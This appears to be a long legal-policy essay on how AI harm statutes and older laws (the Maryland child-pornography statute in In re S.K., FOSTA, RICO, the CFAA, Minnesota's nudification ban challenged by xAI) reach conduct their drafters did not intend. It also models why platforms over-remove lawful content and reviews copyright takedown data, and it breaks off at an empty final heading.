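# Forecasting how AI harm statutes get applied beyond their intended targets

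## What it means for a law to be applied beyond its target

Lawmakers usually pass a statute with a particular kind of wrongdoer in mind. Off-target application is the use of that statute against other people or conduct, or the loss of lawful activity because people fear the statute. The problem is familiar from child-protection and internet law, and it is now a concern for AI harm statutes, which create duties or penalties aimed at harms that AI causes or worsens, such as fake intimate images or unsafe chatbots. Many of these statutes are too new to have much enforcement history, so forecasts of how officials and companies will use them have to start from older laws.

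One such law is Maryland's child pornography statute. During the 2016–17 school year, a sixteen-year-old girl, identified in court as S.K., sent two close friends a sexually explicit video of herself in a private group chat. One of the friends fell out with her, the video spread through the school, and both recipients took it to the police officer stationed there. S.K. gave the officer a written statement, believing he was there to stop the video from spreading. The county prosecutor charged her in juvenile court with distributing child pornography, and in August 2019 the state's highest court upheld the finding against her. The act in the video was legal because the age of consent in Maryland is sixteen, but Getty (2019), in *In re: S.K.*, wrote for the majority that the statute was "all-encompassing" and that judges could not read an exception for minors into it.

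The juvenile court put S.K. on electronic monitoring for about three weeks and then on probation with weekly drug tests and an anger management class. An adult would have faced up to ten years in prison. Moon (2019), a state legislator writing for a coalition against sexual assault, pointed out that the alleged perpetrator and the victim were the same person.

### The forms it takes

S.K. was an unintended defendant. Court files record that kind of off-target application fairly well, because somebody has to bring a charge, but much of the rest never produces a court case. Over-removal happens when an intermediary, meaning a service that carries or hosts what other people say or make, deletes lawful material to avoid legal trouble. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Daphne Keller, a platform-law scholar at Stanford, explains that lawmakers can cause it by nominally banning only illegal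 content, but in terms so unclear that platforms take down legal speech as well. A chilling effect happens earlier, when people never post something or never build a tool because they fear the legal consequences.

Selective enforcement occurs when an official uses a law against some violators and spares others for reasons unrelated to the harm done. Because it depends on the official's motive, it is easy to allege but hard to prove. In June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, sued a transgender health nonprofit, a month after a federal court had faulted the agency's investigation on First Amendment grounds. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology-policy site Techdirt, called the suit punishment for speech. That is an opponent's reading, written within days of the filing, and counting the case as selective enforcement would require weighing the agency's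 own reasons.

Mission creep is the gradual use of a legal power for purposes other than those its makers stated. For example, New Jersey requires newborn screening for public health, and the state's health department obtains babies' blood samples through it. Pessia (2023) describes a lawsuit, filed in July 2022, which alleges that police sought one baby's sample to investigate the father over a sexual assault in the 1990s. A law-review commentary, *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, treats such cases as two very different government activities, public health and policing, broadening until they overlap.

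Scholars who study surveillance and databases call this "function creep". The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and that none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. "Proper activity" is what the system is for, so there must be some accepted purpose to depart from. The change must also be transformative, as when detectives start using a health database, rather than an expansion of the same activity, as when the database takes in more babies. It is imperceptible because it comes in steps that each look like a little more of the same. It is contestable because nobody noticed the change as it happened, so nobody argued about whether to allow it. Koops also observes that "creep"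 is an accusation that suggests stealth, and that the people who make it seldom explain what has gone wrong.

Koops wrote about data systems, but the Maryland statute grew in much the same way. The 1978 version punished people who drew children under sixteen into making obscene material. Legislators added distribution in 1985 and raised the age from sixteen to eighteen in 1989. Each change was aimed at people who exploit children. After them, sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds could lawfully have sex but could not lawfully send anyone a picture of it, which mattered little until teenagers had phones with cameras.

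An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that definitions like Koops's make function creep look like an exception. It argues that algorithmic systems routinely acquire new functions, and that people should expect repurposing wherever somebody holds data. For a forecaster, the dispute is over whether to assume by default that a new power will stay within its original purpose or that it will spread. The essay's argument rests on how easily software and data can be put to new uses. Statutes are harder to repurpose, so applying the argument to them requires evidence from past laws.

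### Deciding whether a use is off-target

The test compares a use of the law with its text, the purpose its sponsors stated, and the examples they gave when they passed it.

The text of the law covers S.K. because Maryland's code defines a minor as an individual under eighteen and a "person" as any individual or company, so a minor is also a person. Her lawyers replied that the person and the minor must be different people in the neighbouring clauses, which forbid a person to induce or film a minor, but the court found no ambiguity. The law's stated purpose was different from this use. Testimony in the 1978 file was about prosecuting "those responsible for using children in obscene materials and selling them for profit", and a delegate said in 1989 that the aim was to send a message to people who would exploit minors. The examples were of the commercial trade. Applying the law to S.K. was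 therefore lawful but off-target. This combination is usual because judges throw out charges that the wording does not support, so most off-target prosecutions that survive are ones the text allows.

In response, the state made a serious argument that legislators wanted to eradicate this material whoever sent it, since they had repeatedly widened the statute. It added that a private video can end up with adults who trade in such material. Whether the statute's purpose covers S.K. depends on how generally that purpose is stated. It does if the purpose is to eradicate the images, but not if it is to catch people who exploit children. The sponsors' examples are the best check, because they show which version the sponsors had in mind, and all of them involved someone exploiting a child.

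Applying a law to new technology does not by itself take the law beyond its target. The prosecutor also charged S.K. under an obscenity law that lists the items nobody may show to a minor, including a "film". A lower court held that a phone video was not a film, but the top court disagreed because legislators had amended the list in 1995 to close loopholes that modern technology had opened. If an adult had sent the same video to children, that reading would have served the law's purpose.

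### Unforeseen, denied or accepted

People tend to call all such results "unintended", whether legislators didn't foresee them or knew about them and didn't mind. Maryland's legislators could hardly have foreseen teenage sexting in 1989; *Black's Law Dictionary* dates the word "sexting" to 2005. By March 2019 they knew about S.K., because a delegate from her county had introduced a bill to exempt minors. The committee heard the bill and took no further action. In the same session, the legislature widened the related possession offence to cover computer-generated images indistinguishable from a real child, partly with deepfakes in mind.

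The legislature acted two years later. According to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' note on *Juveniles* (2021), the bill made sexting a mitigating factor in juvenile cases under these laws. The Maryland General Assembly's summary of *Juveniles* adds that courts may not order community detention for sexting except in extraordinary circumstances, and may send the child to an educational programme. Sexting could still be a violation, so from then on this use of the laws was foreseen and accepted, though with milder consequences.

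Critics predict other effects before the vote, and the bill's sponsors deny them. Keller sees this in disputes over the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill. Critics say it would make platforms suppress lawful speech, while defenders say it concerns only platforms' systems. Keller asked a customised version of ChatGPT what a platform would have to keep from children under the bill. It listed nine categories of content, including violent material of a kind that the Supreme Court has held to be protected speech. The list may be based on a misreading of the bill, but a cautious compliance department could misread it in the same way.

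Supporters of FOSTA, a 2018 federal law, presented it as a measure against online sex trafficking. Sex workers suffered when it passed, and commentators described the harm as an unintended result of a well-meant law. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, calls that account "utter nonsense". The law made it a federal crime to run a computer service with intent to promote or facilitate another person's prostitution, whether or not any trafficking took place. When Albert wrote, the only prosecution under that provision had ended in a guilty plea for promoting prostitution, with no trafficking charge. Sex workers had also warned before the vote that they could lose, among other things, the means of screening clients and their shared lists of dangerous ones. Some of the bill's backers, such as the Coalition Against Trafficking in Women, wanted to end all prostitution, so for them the harm to the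 trade was a benefit.

The point about the text is the strongest, and it changes the classification. A prosecution for promoting consensual sex work is hard to call off-target when the statute names that conduct, whatever the speeches said about trafficking. The backers' aims are weaker evidence, since Albert grants that only some anti-trafficking groups hold that view, and a senator could vote for the bill without sharing it. The warnings matter most for forecasting. The effect was foreseeable, since people who knew the trade predicted it. Still, opponents of most bills predict harm, so one accurate set of warnings is weak evidence that such warnings are generally reliable.

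### Who enforces, and what limits them

Prosecutors decide which criminal charges to bring, and the prosecutor in S.K.'s county was free to drop the case. Agencies enforce the duties that statutes place on companies. State attorneys general, most of whom are elected, sue on behalf of the public, often under consumer-protection law. Private plaintiffs can sue where a statute gives them a private right of action. If the statute also sets statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation that requires no proof of loss, even small claims can be worth a lawyer's time.

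Two American legal rules limit all of these enforcers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York case in which Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage, sued the online service Prodigy over a message-board post and won because Prodigy moderated its boards. The R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media*, which defends the law, calls the result the "moderator's dilemma". A service could either leave everything up or delete anything that might provoke a lawsuit. Section 230 removed much of the pressure to delete too much, and also protected services that take material down in good faith. It has never blocked federal criminal charges, and FOSTA made an exception for some state charges.

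Whether Section 230 covers AI is unsettled. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate in March 2026 that it should not protect a company from liability for its own model's output. The law's immunity covers information that somebody else provides, and Carson argues in *Learning From Section 230* that the company trained, tuned and deployed the model that wrote the words. A site that only hosts what users made with AI may still have protection. The R Street Institute worries that a carve-out could be so wide that a company would be liable when a user runs a fraudulent tax return through its spellchecker.

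The other limit is overbreadth, a First Amendment doctrine that lets a court strike down a whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech relative to what it may legitimately forbid. The challenger's own speech need not be protected. In July 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, AI tools that undress people in photographs. Masnick, in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), condemns the tools and the company but still thinks the ban is far too broad. Overbreadth is narrower than off-target application because it concerns only speech that the Constitution protects. The Supreme Court held in 1982 that states may ban the distribution of sexual material involving minors, so the doctrine offered S.K. little.

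American AI harm statutes fall into four main families. Intimate-image laws punish people who share sexual pictures, including fakes, without consent, and may require platforms to remove the pictures. Election-deepfake laws restrict or require labels on deceptive AI-made audio and video of candidates, usually close to a vote. Companion-chatbot laws require companies whose chatbots act as friends or partners to take steps such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine. Frontier-developer laws require the companies that train the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

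### The opposite error

A law can also be too narrow, or too little used, to help the people it was meant for. The federal Take It Down Act addresses such a failure. Victims of intimate-image abuse had little power to make platforms act, and the Act gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's request to remove the image. The duty extends to deepfakes and copies of the image, according to an FTC alert reprinted by Hays Post (2026). In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), the FTC asks people to report platforms that miss the deadline.

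Carson's complaint about Section 230 is that it left parents whose children had been harmed with no case to bring. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law to protect a service that knew about specific harmful posts and left them up, and later courts extended that protection to product design.

S.K.'s own case contains both errors. One of the two friends testified that the other had passed the video around the school. The other friend denied showing it to anyone, and at the time of the hearing the state had charged neither of them. Protecting victims was also one of the majority's reasons for refusing to limit the statute to minors who could not consent. With that limit, prosecutors would have had to prove the local age of consent for images made abroad of children nobody could identify.

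Law professor Gregory Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to general law, because technology-specific statutes entrench incumbents and invite biased enforcement. S.K.'s case complicates this view, because a general statute much older than the smartphone was applied to her and a specific one brought relief to teenagers like her. But Dickinson puts the most trust in judge-made law, which courts can adapt, whereas Maryland's judges thought they were bound by the wording of a criminal statute.

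Specific relief is also hard to draft. The 2019 bill that died in committee would have exempted anyone under eighteen from the ban on making or distributing such material, and its sponsor told the committee the wording was too broad. It would have protected S.K., but also any seventeen-year-old who filmed the abuse of a younger child.

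## How broad wording reaches conduct lawmakers did not have in mind

The failed Maryland exemption was too wide because it depended only on the age of the person charged, which is easy to prove. Prohibitions become too wide in much the same way. Lawmakers picture a wrongdoer with several features, but a prosecutor must prove every feature in the legal definition. Drafters therefore tend to keep the features that leave evidence and drop those that are hard to prove, such as motive. The law then covers everyone who has the remaining features.

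RICO, the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970, is the standard American example. Congress wanted to stop the Mafia from taking over legitimate businesses. A law against belonging to the Mafia would have raised constitutional problems, and membership would have been hard to prove, so the drafters instead listed offences that mobsters commit, from murder to mail fraud. They made it illegal to run an enterprise through a "pattern" of these offences, which can be as few as two within ten years. A shopkeeper who twice uses the post to cheat customers has committed two offences on the list. Senator John McClellan, the sponsor, wrote in 1970 that no effective statute could reach most of organised crime's commercial activity without including offences that other people commonly commit.

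### Where the Supreme Court followed the words

RICO also lets private victims sue for triple damages, and most of the spillover came from these suits. In *Sedima v. Imrex* (1985), a Belgian company accused its American joint-venture partner of padding bills by at least $175,000. Nobody suggested that the partner was involved in organized crime. An appeals court dismissed the RICO claim, partly because the partner had no criminal conviction, but the Supreme Court revived it by five votes to four.

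Justice Byron White conceded that plaintiffs were using the civil RICO provision almost entirely against ordinary businesses. An American Bar Association task force had examined 270 civil RICO cases and found that only 9% alleged crimes of a kind associated with professional criminals. White wrote that unexpected uses prove a statute is broad, not that it is ambiguous, and that Congress would have to fix any defect. Ten years later, Congress fixed part of the problem by barring most RICO suits based on securities fraud.

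In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), Joseph Oncale sued over his treatment on an oil platform in the Gulf of Mexico, where male colleagues sexually humiliated him and one threatened him with rape. He relied on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids discrimination at work because of a person's sex. The lower courts held that the law never covered harassment of one man by another. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, agreed that Congress had been thinking of something else in 1964, but held that the law could still apply because prohibitions often extend to "reasonably comparable evils". The Court used similar reasoning to protect gay and transgender workers in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

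The sponsors' examples did not include claims like Oncale's, but his claim fits the law's purpose if that purpose is fair treatment at work regardless of sex. A narrower definition would have left him with no claim under the Act. Broad wording therefore does some good, and a forecaster who counts every unforeseen use as a harm will overstate the harm it does.

### Where the Court narrowed them

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had gotten her close friend pregnant. She spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least two dozen times, and the friend once suffered a burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the international treaty on chemical weapons, and she received a six-year prison sentence. The law defines a chemical weapon to include any chemical that can cause death, temporary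 incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices voted to overturn the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the government's reading would make a chemical weapons offender of a parent who put vinegar in a goldfish tank. Without a clear statement from Congress, he would not assume it meant to take over local assault cases. Justice Scalia agreed with the result, but he thought the statute plainly covered Bond and would have held it unconstitutional as applied to her.

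A year later the Court took up *Yates v. United States* (2015). An officer had found 72 undersized red grouper on John Yates's boat, and Yates told his crew to throw them overboard. Prosecutors used a section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. The section sets a penalty of up to twenty years in prison for destroying a "record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Based on the words before it, four justices read "tangible object" to mean something people use to record or preserve information. Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote for Yates on narrower grounds. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the four dissenters that the term includes fish.

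*Fischer v. United States* (2024) concerned another provision of the same 2002 Act. The provision's first part punishes people who destroy or conceal evidence, and its second part punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" an official proceeding. Prosecutors used the second part against hundreds of people who had entered the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Court held, six to three, that this part covered only interference with records, objects and other things used in a proceeding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, accepted that nobody in Congress had imagined January 6 when they wrote the provision, but argued that statutes often go further than the problem that inspired them.

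### What separates the two lines

Barrett's 2024 dissent in Fischer v. United States reasons much like White's 1985 majority opinion in Sedima v. Imrex. Congress did not foresee the conduct in any of the cases, so they cannot be sorted by whether it did.

The better predictor is whether the statute's wording gives judges a basis for reading it narrowly. Judges could limit "tangible object" because it followed "record, document", and "otherwise obstructs" because it followed a clause on evidence. In *Bond* the term being defined was "chemical weapon", which few people would use for what Bond did. The defendants in *Sedima* and *Oncale* had no such phrase to point to, so they had to ask the courts to add a limit that Congress had left out.

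Judges weigh penalties too, and are warier of surprising people with prison than with a lawsuit. The statutes in *Yates* and *Fischer* carried up to twenty years. They also consider how many ordinary people the broad reading would make criminals. But neither factor is enough to narrow a statute unless its text supports a narrower reading. S.K., the Maryland teenager, was a surprising defendant under a statute with a ten-year maximum, and the judges still found its wording plain.

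Divided votes make prediction even harder. The justices split 4–1–4 in *Yates*, and Justice Kagan dissented in both that case and *Fischer*. Such rulings also don't help everyone who was charged. Yates threw the fish overboard in 2007 and won in 2015, after he had served his thirty-day sentence. Most federal defendants plead guilty, so appeals courts seldom review how prosecutors read the statute in their cases.

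### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The slowest of these corrections was to computer crime law. In 1983 a group of young hackers from Milwaukee broke into computers at a cancer hospital and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the film *WarGames* showed a teenager nearly starting a nuclear war over a telephone line. A House committee cited the film in its report. Theft and trespass laws were a poor fit, since someone who copies a file doesn't take it away from its owner. Congress passed the first federal computer-crime law in 1984, mainly to protect national security secrets, financial records and government computers.

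In 1986 Congress rewrote its earlier computer crime law as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Act punishes people who get into a computer "without authorization", such as outside hackers, and insiders who "exceed authorized access" by using permitted access to get or change information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". It does not specify who decides what a user is entitled to. If the computer's owner decides, an employer's handbook or a website's terms of service can determine what is a federal crime.

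Other amendments made that question matter to almost everyone. In 1994 Congress let private parties sue, and in 1996 and 2008 it expanded the definition of protected computers to cover practically anything connected to the internet. Over several votes, a law about sensitive government and bank computers came to cover office laptops.

In 2006 a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, helped create a fake MySpace profile of a teenage boy, used to befriend a thirteen-year-old girl. The girl killed herself after messages from the account turned cruel. Missouri prosecutors found no state law under which to charge Drew. Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, near MySpace's headquarters, charged her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that she had accessed MySpace's servers without authorisation by breaking its rule against false profiles. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours in 2008. The trial judge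 threw out the verdict the next year because that theory would let website owners decide what was a crime and give users no fair warning of it.

Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist, downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR archive through the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. He faced decades in prison on felony charges under the CFAA and the wire fraud statute, and killed himself in January 2013 before trial. His conduct was closer to the law's target than Drew's, since he had worked around attempts to block him. Critics objected mostly to the severity of the threatened punishment. Members of Congress introduced a bill named after him to remove breaches of terms of service from the Act, but it never passed.

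Appeals courts disagreed about whether insiders who looked up a record for a forbidden reason could be committing a federal crime. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, had accepted the broad reading, under which they could. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that reading in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), where Judge Alex Kozinski observed that it could make criminals of people who exaggerate their looks on dating sites. The split lasted nine years.

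The Supreme Court settled that point in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took about $5,000 from a man working with the FBI to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had valid credentials but no police reason for the search. Barrett, writing for six justices, relied largely on the word "so" in the statute, which she read to mean that the information must be off limits to someone using the computer in the way the defendant was allowed to use it. Van Buren was allowed to open the database, so opening it for a bad reason did not exceed his access.

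Barrett added that the government's reading would cover "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer. But she treated that consequence only as added support for her own reading, calling it "extra icing on a cake already frosted", a phrase from Kagan's dissent in *Yates*. The three dissenters replied that entitlement ordinarily depends on circumstances, so a valet who may park a car is not entitled to take it for a joyride.

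The Justice Department had told the Court that it would not pursue trivial cases. Barrett noted that its charging policy said only that prosecution over terms of service "may not be warranted". In May 2022 the Department replaced that policy and told prosecutors not to charge people who merely embellish a dating profile, use a pseudonym on a social network or check sports scores at work, and not to charge good-faith security research. Prosecutors must consult the Department's computer-crime specialists before bringing charges. These limits are more specific than anything in *Van Buren*, which left open whether a contract, as opposed to a technical barrier, can put information off limits. But they are easier to undo and do not bind private plaintiffs or state prosecutors.

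### General law and the people it missed

Dickinson uses the CFAA as a case study in *Law Proofing the Future*, in the part about biased enforcement and officials whose interests diverge from the public's. The article places the statute in a longer history in which new technologies, from the printing press and the elevator onwards, provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. Lawmakers tend to legislate before anybody knows how people will use the invention, and amending the law later is slow. Dickinson concludes that changes to the law should be "rare, modest, and general".

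The CFAA's record supports part of this. Congress was alarmed when it wrote the law, and 35 years passed before the Supreme Court settled what "exceeds authorized access" meant. But the trouble came from the law's vague, general terms. A specific rule, such as a ban on defeating a password, would not have reached Lori Drew. Dickinson prefers judge-made law, though, and Orin Kerr, a law professor whose 2016 article Dickinson cites, proposed that courts work out the CFAA's meaning that way, drawing on social norms about trespass.

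Declining to legislate does not reliably prevent misuse of existing laws. In Drew's case, federal prosecutors turned to a computer-crime statute because Missouri had no specific law. Victims have a stronger objection, which is that general law sometimes offers no workable remedy. Three women made that complaint to Minnesota legislators in February 2026, after a trusted friend had used AI to make pornographic images of them and, according to one of the women, of more than 80 others.

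### Minnesota's nudification ban

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes testimony about the harm to three victims. One missed two months of work and went into debt, and another wonders in restaurants who has seen the image of her. The memorandum also explains why the state thought existing laws fell short. Minnesota already had a deepfake law, and the federal Take It Down Act covers removal, but both help only after somebody has found the image. A criminal charge also requires an identifiable culprit within reach of the state's courts, and more than half of victims do not know who did it.

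So the legislature targeted the tool with House File 1606, which forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other software to let people use it to "nudify" images. The definition covers pictures "altered or generated to depict an intimate part not depicted in an original" image of an identifiable person, if they are "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe" that the body part is that person's. The law exempts work that depends on a human creator's own skill and judgment, such as manual photo editing.

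The definition leaves out several features of the abuse described in the testimony. It does not mention consent, sexual purpose or publication. The drafters took the meaning of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual assault law, where it includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and "breast of a human being". That list was written for unwanted touching, such as a stranger's hand on an inner thigh, but a picture of an inner thigh may be harmless, as in an advertisement for shorts.

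The law covers consensual edits. The state's lawyers accept this and reply that an adult who wants a nude photograph of herself can take one. Leaving out a consent exception makes practical sense because software cannot tell whether the person in a photograph agreed, and the exception could become a box that every user ticks. But all the testimony was about people who had not agreed, so applying the law to consensual edits is lawful but off-target, as in S.K.'s case.

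The ban covers images of people in swimwear if the original photograph showed more clothing. The state says it applies to an image of a clothed person whom software has put into a Speedo, but not to a photograph of a competitive swimmer wearing one. This reading protects people from a real form of harassment, but it would also seem to prohibit a shop's virtual fitting room from showing a willing customer in a bikini. xAI is an odd company to raise the point, because it announced in January 2026 that it had stopped Grok, its chatbot, from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and underwear, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

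Whether Minnesota's ban covers images of shirtless men depends on whether a man's chest is a "breast of a human being". The state wants its own courts to decide what the borrowed definition means. xAI gave the example of a politician redrawn as a bare-chested strongman. The state did not deny that the ban could reach such a picture, but answered that people may still make one with tools like Photoshop.

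Whether the definition covers **medical images** depends on the original photograph. If a surgeon starts with a picture of a patient's bare chest, software that changes its shape adds no intimate part that was missing. But if a woman has lost a breast to cancer and wants to see a reconstruction, the software must add a breast that is not in any original. The state's advice to take a photograph does not help her, and the definition has no medical exception.

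Satire has the best protection because of the realism requirement. The state argues that parody is exempt because nobody reasonably takes it as fact. According to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law*, xAI's complaint gave the example of an AI image of the governor of Illinois and a former governor of New Jersey as sumo wrestlers. A viewer would know that the match never took place. But the statute's test is whether the body looks like the man's own, so the law could cover a photorealistic joke, and a company would have to guess how a court would rule.

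### The fight over the ban

xAI makes two related complaints: that the ban restricts too much protected speech, and that it holds a company liable for what users manage to produce, whether or not the company knew or had tried to stop them. A violation carries a civil penalty of up to $500,000, and victims can also sue. Taken together, these terms give a company reason to refuse anything near the line. The state's lawyers respond that xAI knows very well what its product does. By the company's own count, in 2026 alone it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material.

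An overbreadth challenge requires comparing a law's unconstitutional applications with its legitimate ones, and on the evidence so far the state has the stronger argument. The ban plainly applies to much that the Constitution does not protect, including sexual images of children and obscenity. Legislators received an estimate that Grok users made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, about 23,000 of them of children. xAI gave no figure for the lawful images that the ban would stop, and a few awkward examples are rarely enough to show overbreadth.

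The state's other arguments are weaker. It says the ban regulates a tool, not content, but deciding whether the tool has broken the law requires looking at what the picture shows. It also argues that people can make the same image in other ways, which is most persuasive for the strongman and least persuasive for the cancer patient. The legislature could have fixed some of these problems by naming exceptions, and Minnesota's highest court upheld a narrower law on sharing intimate images in 2020.

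On August 18, the US Justice Department argued that Minnesota's nudify ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, but it took no position on whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

No court has relied on any of this so far. Legislators passed the ban 197 to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, and the governor signed it on May 7. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. Federal district judge Donovan Frank refused on July 31, the day before the ban took effect. He wrote in *Order* (2026) that xAI's wait of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate".

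On September 4 Frank also refused a preliminary injunction, citing the delay, the lack of irreparable harm and a public interest that tipped "steeply" towards the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the merits, according to the docket summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed the same day. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit halted the ban during the appeal, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence of what the judges think about free speech. There appears to have been no later ruling by early December.

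The ban had changed Grok before any of the rulings on appeal. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI told the court it had disabled nudification for users in the state, added limits that apply only there, and seen moderation of Minnesotans' image-editing requests rise by more than 10%. Some of the additional refused requests must have been for the abuse that the three women described, but xAI's figure does not separate those from requests involving fitting rooms or jokes.

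## Why platforms remove lawful material

xAI dealt with doubtful pictures by changing Grok's settings for a whole state. Companies that host what other people post usually have to decide one complaint at a time. Somebody writes in to say that a photograph, a review or a video breaks the law, and an employee who knows almost nothing about the people involved has to choose between leaving it up and taking it down. Most legal systems have some version of notice and takedown, in which a complaint like this obliges an intermediary to remove the material or lose legal protection. Over-removal happens because the two possible mistakes seldom cost the company the same amount.

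### The removal rule

Let *p* be the chance that the material is unlawful, given everything the platform knows. Let *e* be the chance that someone punishes the platform for refusing to remove unlawful material, and *L* the size of the penalty. Let *v* be what the platform gains by keeping the material, and *c* what it loses by removing something lawful, for instance because a customer leaves or sues.

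If the platform keeps the item, it gains *v* and pays, on average, *p* × *e* × *L* in penalties. If it removes the item, it pays *c* whenever the item was lawful, which averages (1 − *p*) × *c*. Keeping the item is the better choice only if *v* − *peL* is greater than −(1 − *p*)*c*, which simplifies to:

*p* < (*v* + *c*) / (*eL* + *c*)

The Take It Down Act carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. Suppose a platform that wrongly refuses a removal request has a 1% chance of paying that amount, which makes the expected penalty $530.88. If the item is worth $1 to the platform and a wrongful removal costs nothing, the platform should remove any item with more than about a 0.2% chance of being unlawful ($1 divided by $530.88). It should therefore remove an item even when it is 99% sure the item is lawful. If a wrongful removal costs $50, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the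 platform should keep that item.

Only the penalty comes from a statute. The values of *e*, *v* and *c* are illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. With a one in ten thousand chance of punishment, the threshold would be about 19% even if wrongful removals cost the platform nothing.

Removal may be a large loss to the person who posted the item, but that loss affects the platform's choice only through *v* and *c*. In the United States, *c* is usually small because Section 230 protects good-faith removals and most terms of service let a platform delete content at its discretion.

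Platforms could avoid the problem by checking whether the material is lawful, but checking costs money too. For a platform that would otherwise remove the item, a perfect investigation is worth at most (1 − *p*) × (*v* + *c*). If the item is equally likely to be lawful or unlawful (*p* = 0.5), is worth $1 to the platform (*v* = $1), and can be wrongly removed at no cost (*c* = 0), the investigation is worth at most 50 cents, which pays for little of a moderator's time.

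Real companies do not follow the formula exactly. Keller, who worked on removals at Google for years, writes in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) that many larger companies make a real effort to catch bad removal requests. She expects small companies without lawyers to be the most likely to remove whatever anyone complains about.

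### What copyright complaints contain

Most of the evidence comes from copyright. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet certain conditions, mainly removing material promptly after a complaint. Without that protection, a service risks damages of up to $150,000 in American courts for each work it wilfully infringes.

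Google sends copies of many of the takedown requests it receives to Lumen, a public archive. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield took a random sample of 1,826 requests from the more than 108 million that reached the archive between May and October 2013. Law students and the researchers checked each one by hand. In 4.2% of the requests, the material targeted plainly did not match the work in the complaint, which would mean about 4.5 million such requests in six months. About one in fourteen raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. In total, 28.4% of requests had some feature that cast doubt on them, according to Search Engine Land's *Columbia University researchers claim 28% of Google’s URL takedown requests are invalid*.

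A doubtful request doesn't always lead to a wrongful removal, because a complaint can name the wrong song and still point to a page full of pirated ones. More than two-thirds of the requests in the sample targeted file-sharing and file-search sites, and only 0.3% targeted personal websites or blogs. But Google reported complying with 97.5% of requests at around that time. If that rate held for the sample, at least a quarter of the requests in it were both doubtful and successful.

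Questionable complaints were more common in Google's image search, where ordinary people sent most of the requests, largely against social media pages, blogs and personal sites. In a separate sample of 1,732 image requests, 70% raised serious questions about their validity. One woman sent 53% of the requests in the sample, and all of hers were probably invalid. Without them, the questionable share falls to a little over a third.

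Google gave money for this research. Urban and colleagues disclosed the gift and said that no funder reviewed the methods or results before publication. A critique on a University of Akron blog objects that the sample covers one search engine over one half-year, and that the report's policy proposals go well beyond that sample. The objection is fair for the quantitative data. But the report also includes surveys and interviews with nearly three dozen online services and senders of complaints, and these suggest that Google was unusual. Most of the services received few complaints and still had people read them.

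In other samples, the error rate varies widely depending on who is complaining. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren examined requests to remove 9,890 Israeli web pages from Google's search results. Two-thirds had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from a single person trying to protect a reputation. Of the real copyright requests, at least 88% concerned clear infringement and only 5% were probably mistaken. An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to a new law unless similar people are likely to complain under it.

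### Complaints sent as tests

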